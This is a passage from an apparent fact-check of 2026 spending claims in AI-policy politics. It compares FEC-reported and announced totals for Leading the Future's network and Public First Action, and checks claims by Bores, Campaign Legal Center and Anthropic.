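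The problem with the comparison is that it uses filings for one side and a press statement for the other. The $75 million is what Leading the Future's super PAC had reported to the FEC, and it leaves out the network's nonprofit. The $80 million is the total Public First Action announced, and American Promise was careful to write "claims" for it. Both figures were current at the end of June, and the sorting by network is reasonable.

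When both sides are measured with the same kind of figure, the industry-aligned side leads by 3.3 to 1 in super PAC receipts and by 1.75 to 1 in announced totals. Anthropic's second gift in July brought the announced ratio down to 1.4 to 1. These figures don't support the suggestion that the safety-aligned side had raised more, although it would have been fair to write that the gap was closing.

Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) handled the same difficulty better in February. It gave Leading the Future's reported $50.1 million for 2025 and its announced $125 million in one sentence, so readers could see that the two figures were different.

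### Shorter checks

Bores's claim that his opponents spent "over $10 million" is unsupported. Transformer records $8.16 million in spending against him, so his figure is too high by more than a fifth. Unreported issue ads could in principle make up the difference, but nobody has published evidence of any. In the statement Bond and McDaniel quote, he also doesn't mention that groups supporting him spent about twice as much.

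In its May complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) wrote that a handful of investors "have spent over $125 million" funding Leading the Future's network. The network announced that total in January, and it probably included pledges. Filings available in May showed $75.9 million from all donors, so the records don't support the word "spent". Comparing the $125 million with the $20.8 million that Public First's super PACs had spent on ads by early July would suggest that Leading the Future's network had outspent them 6 to 1, when the real spending ratio was 1.2 to 1.

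The evidence supported Anthropic's remark about "vast resources" when the company made it. Leading the Future had received about $75 million by then, including $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz the day before. Public First Action's only known transfer to its super PACs by that date was $50,000.
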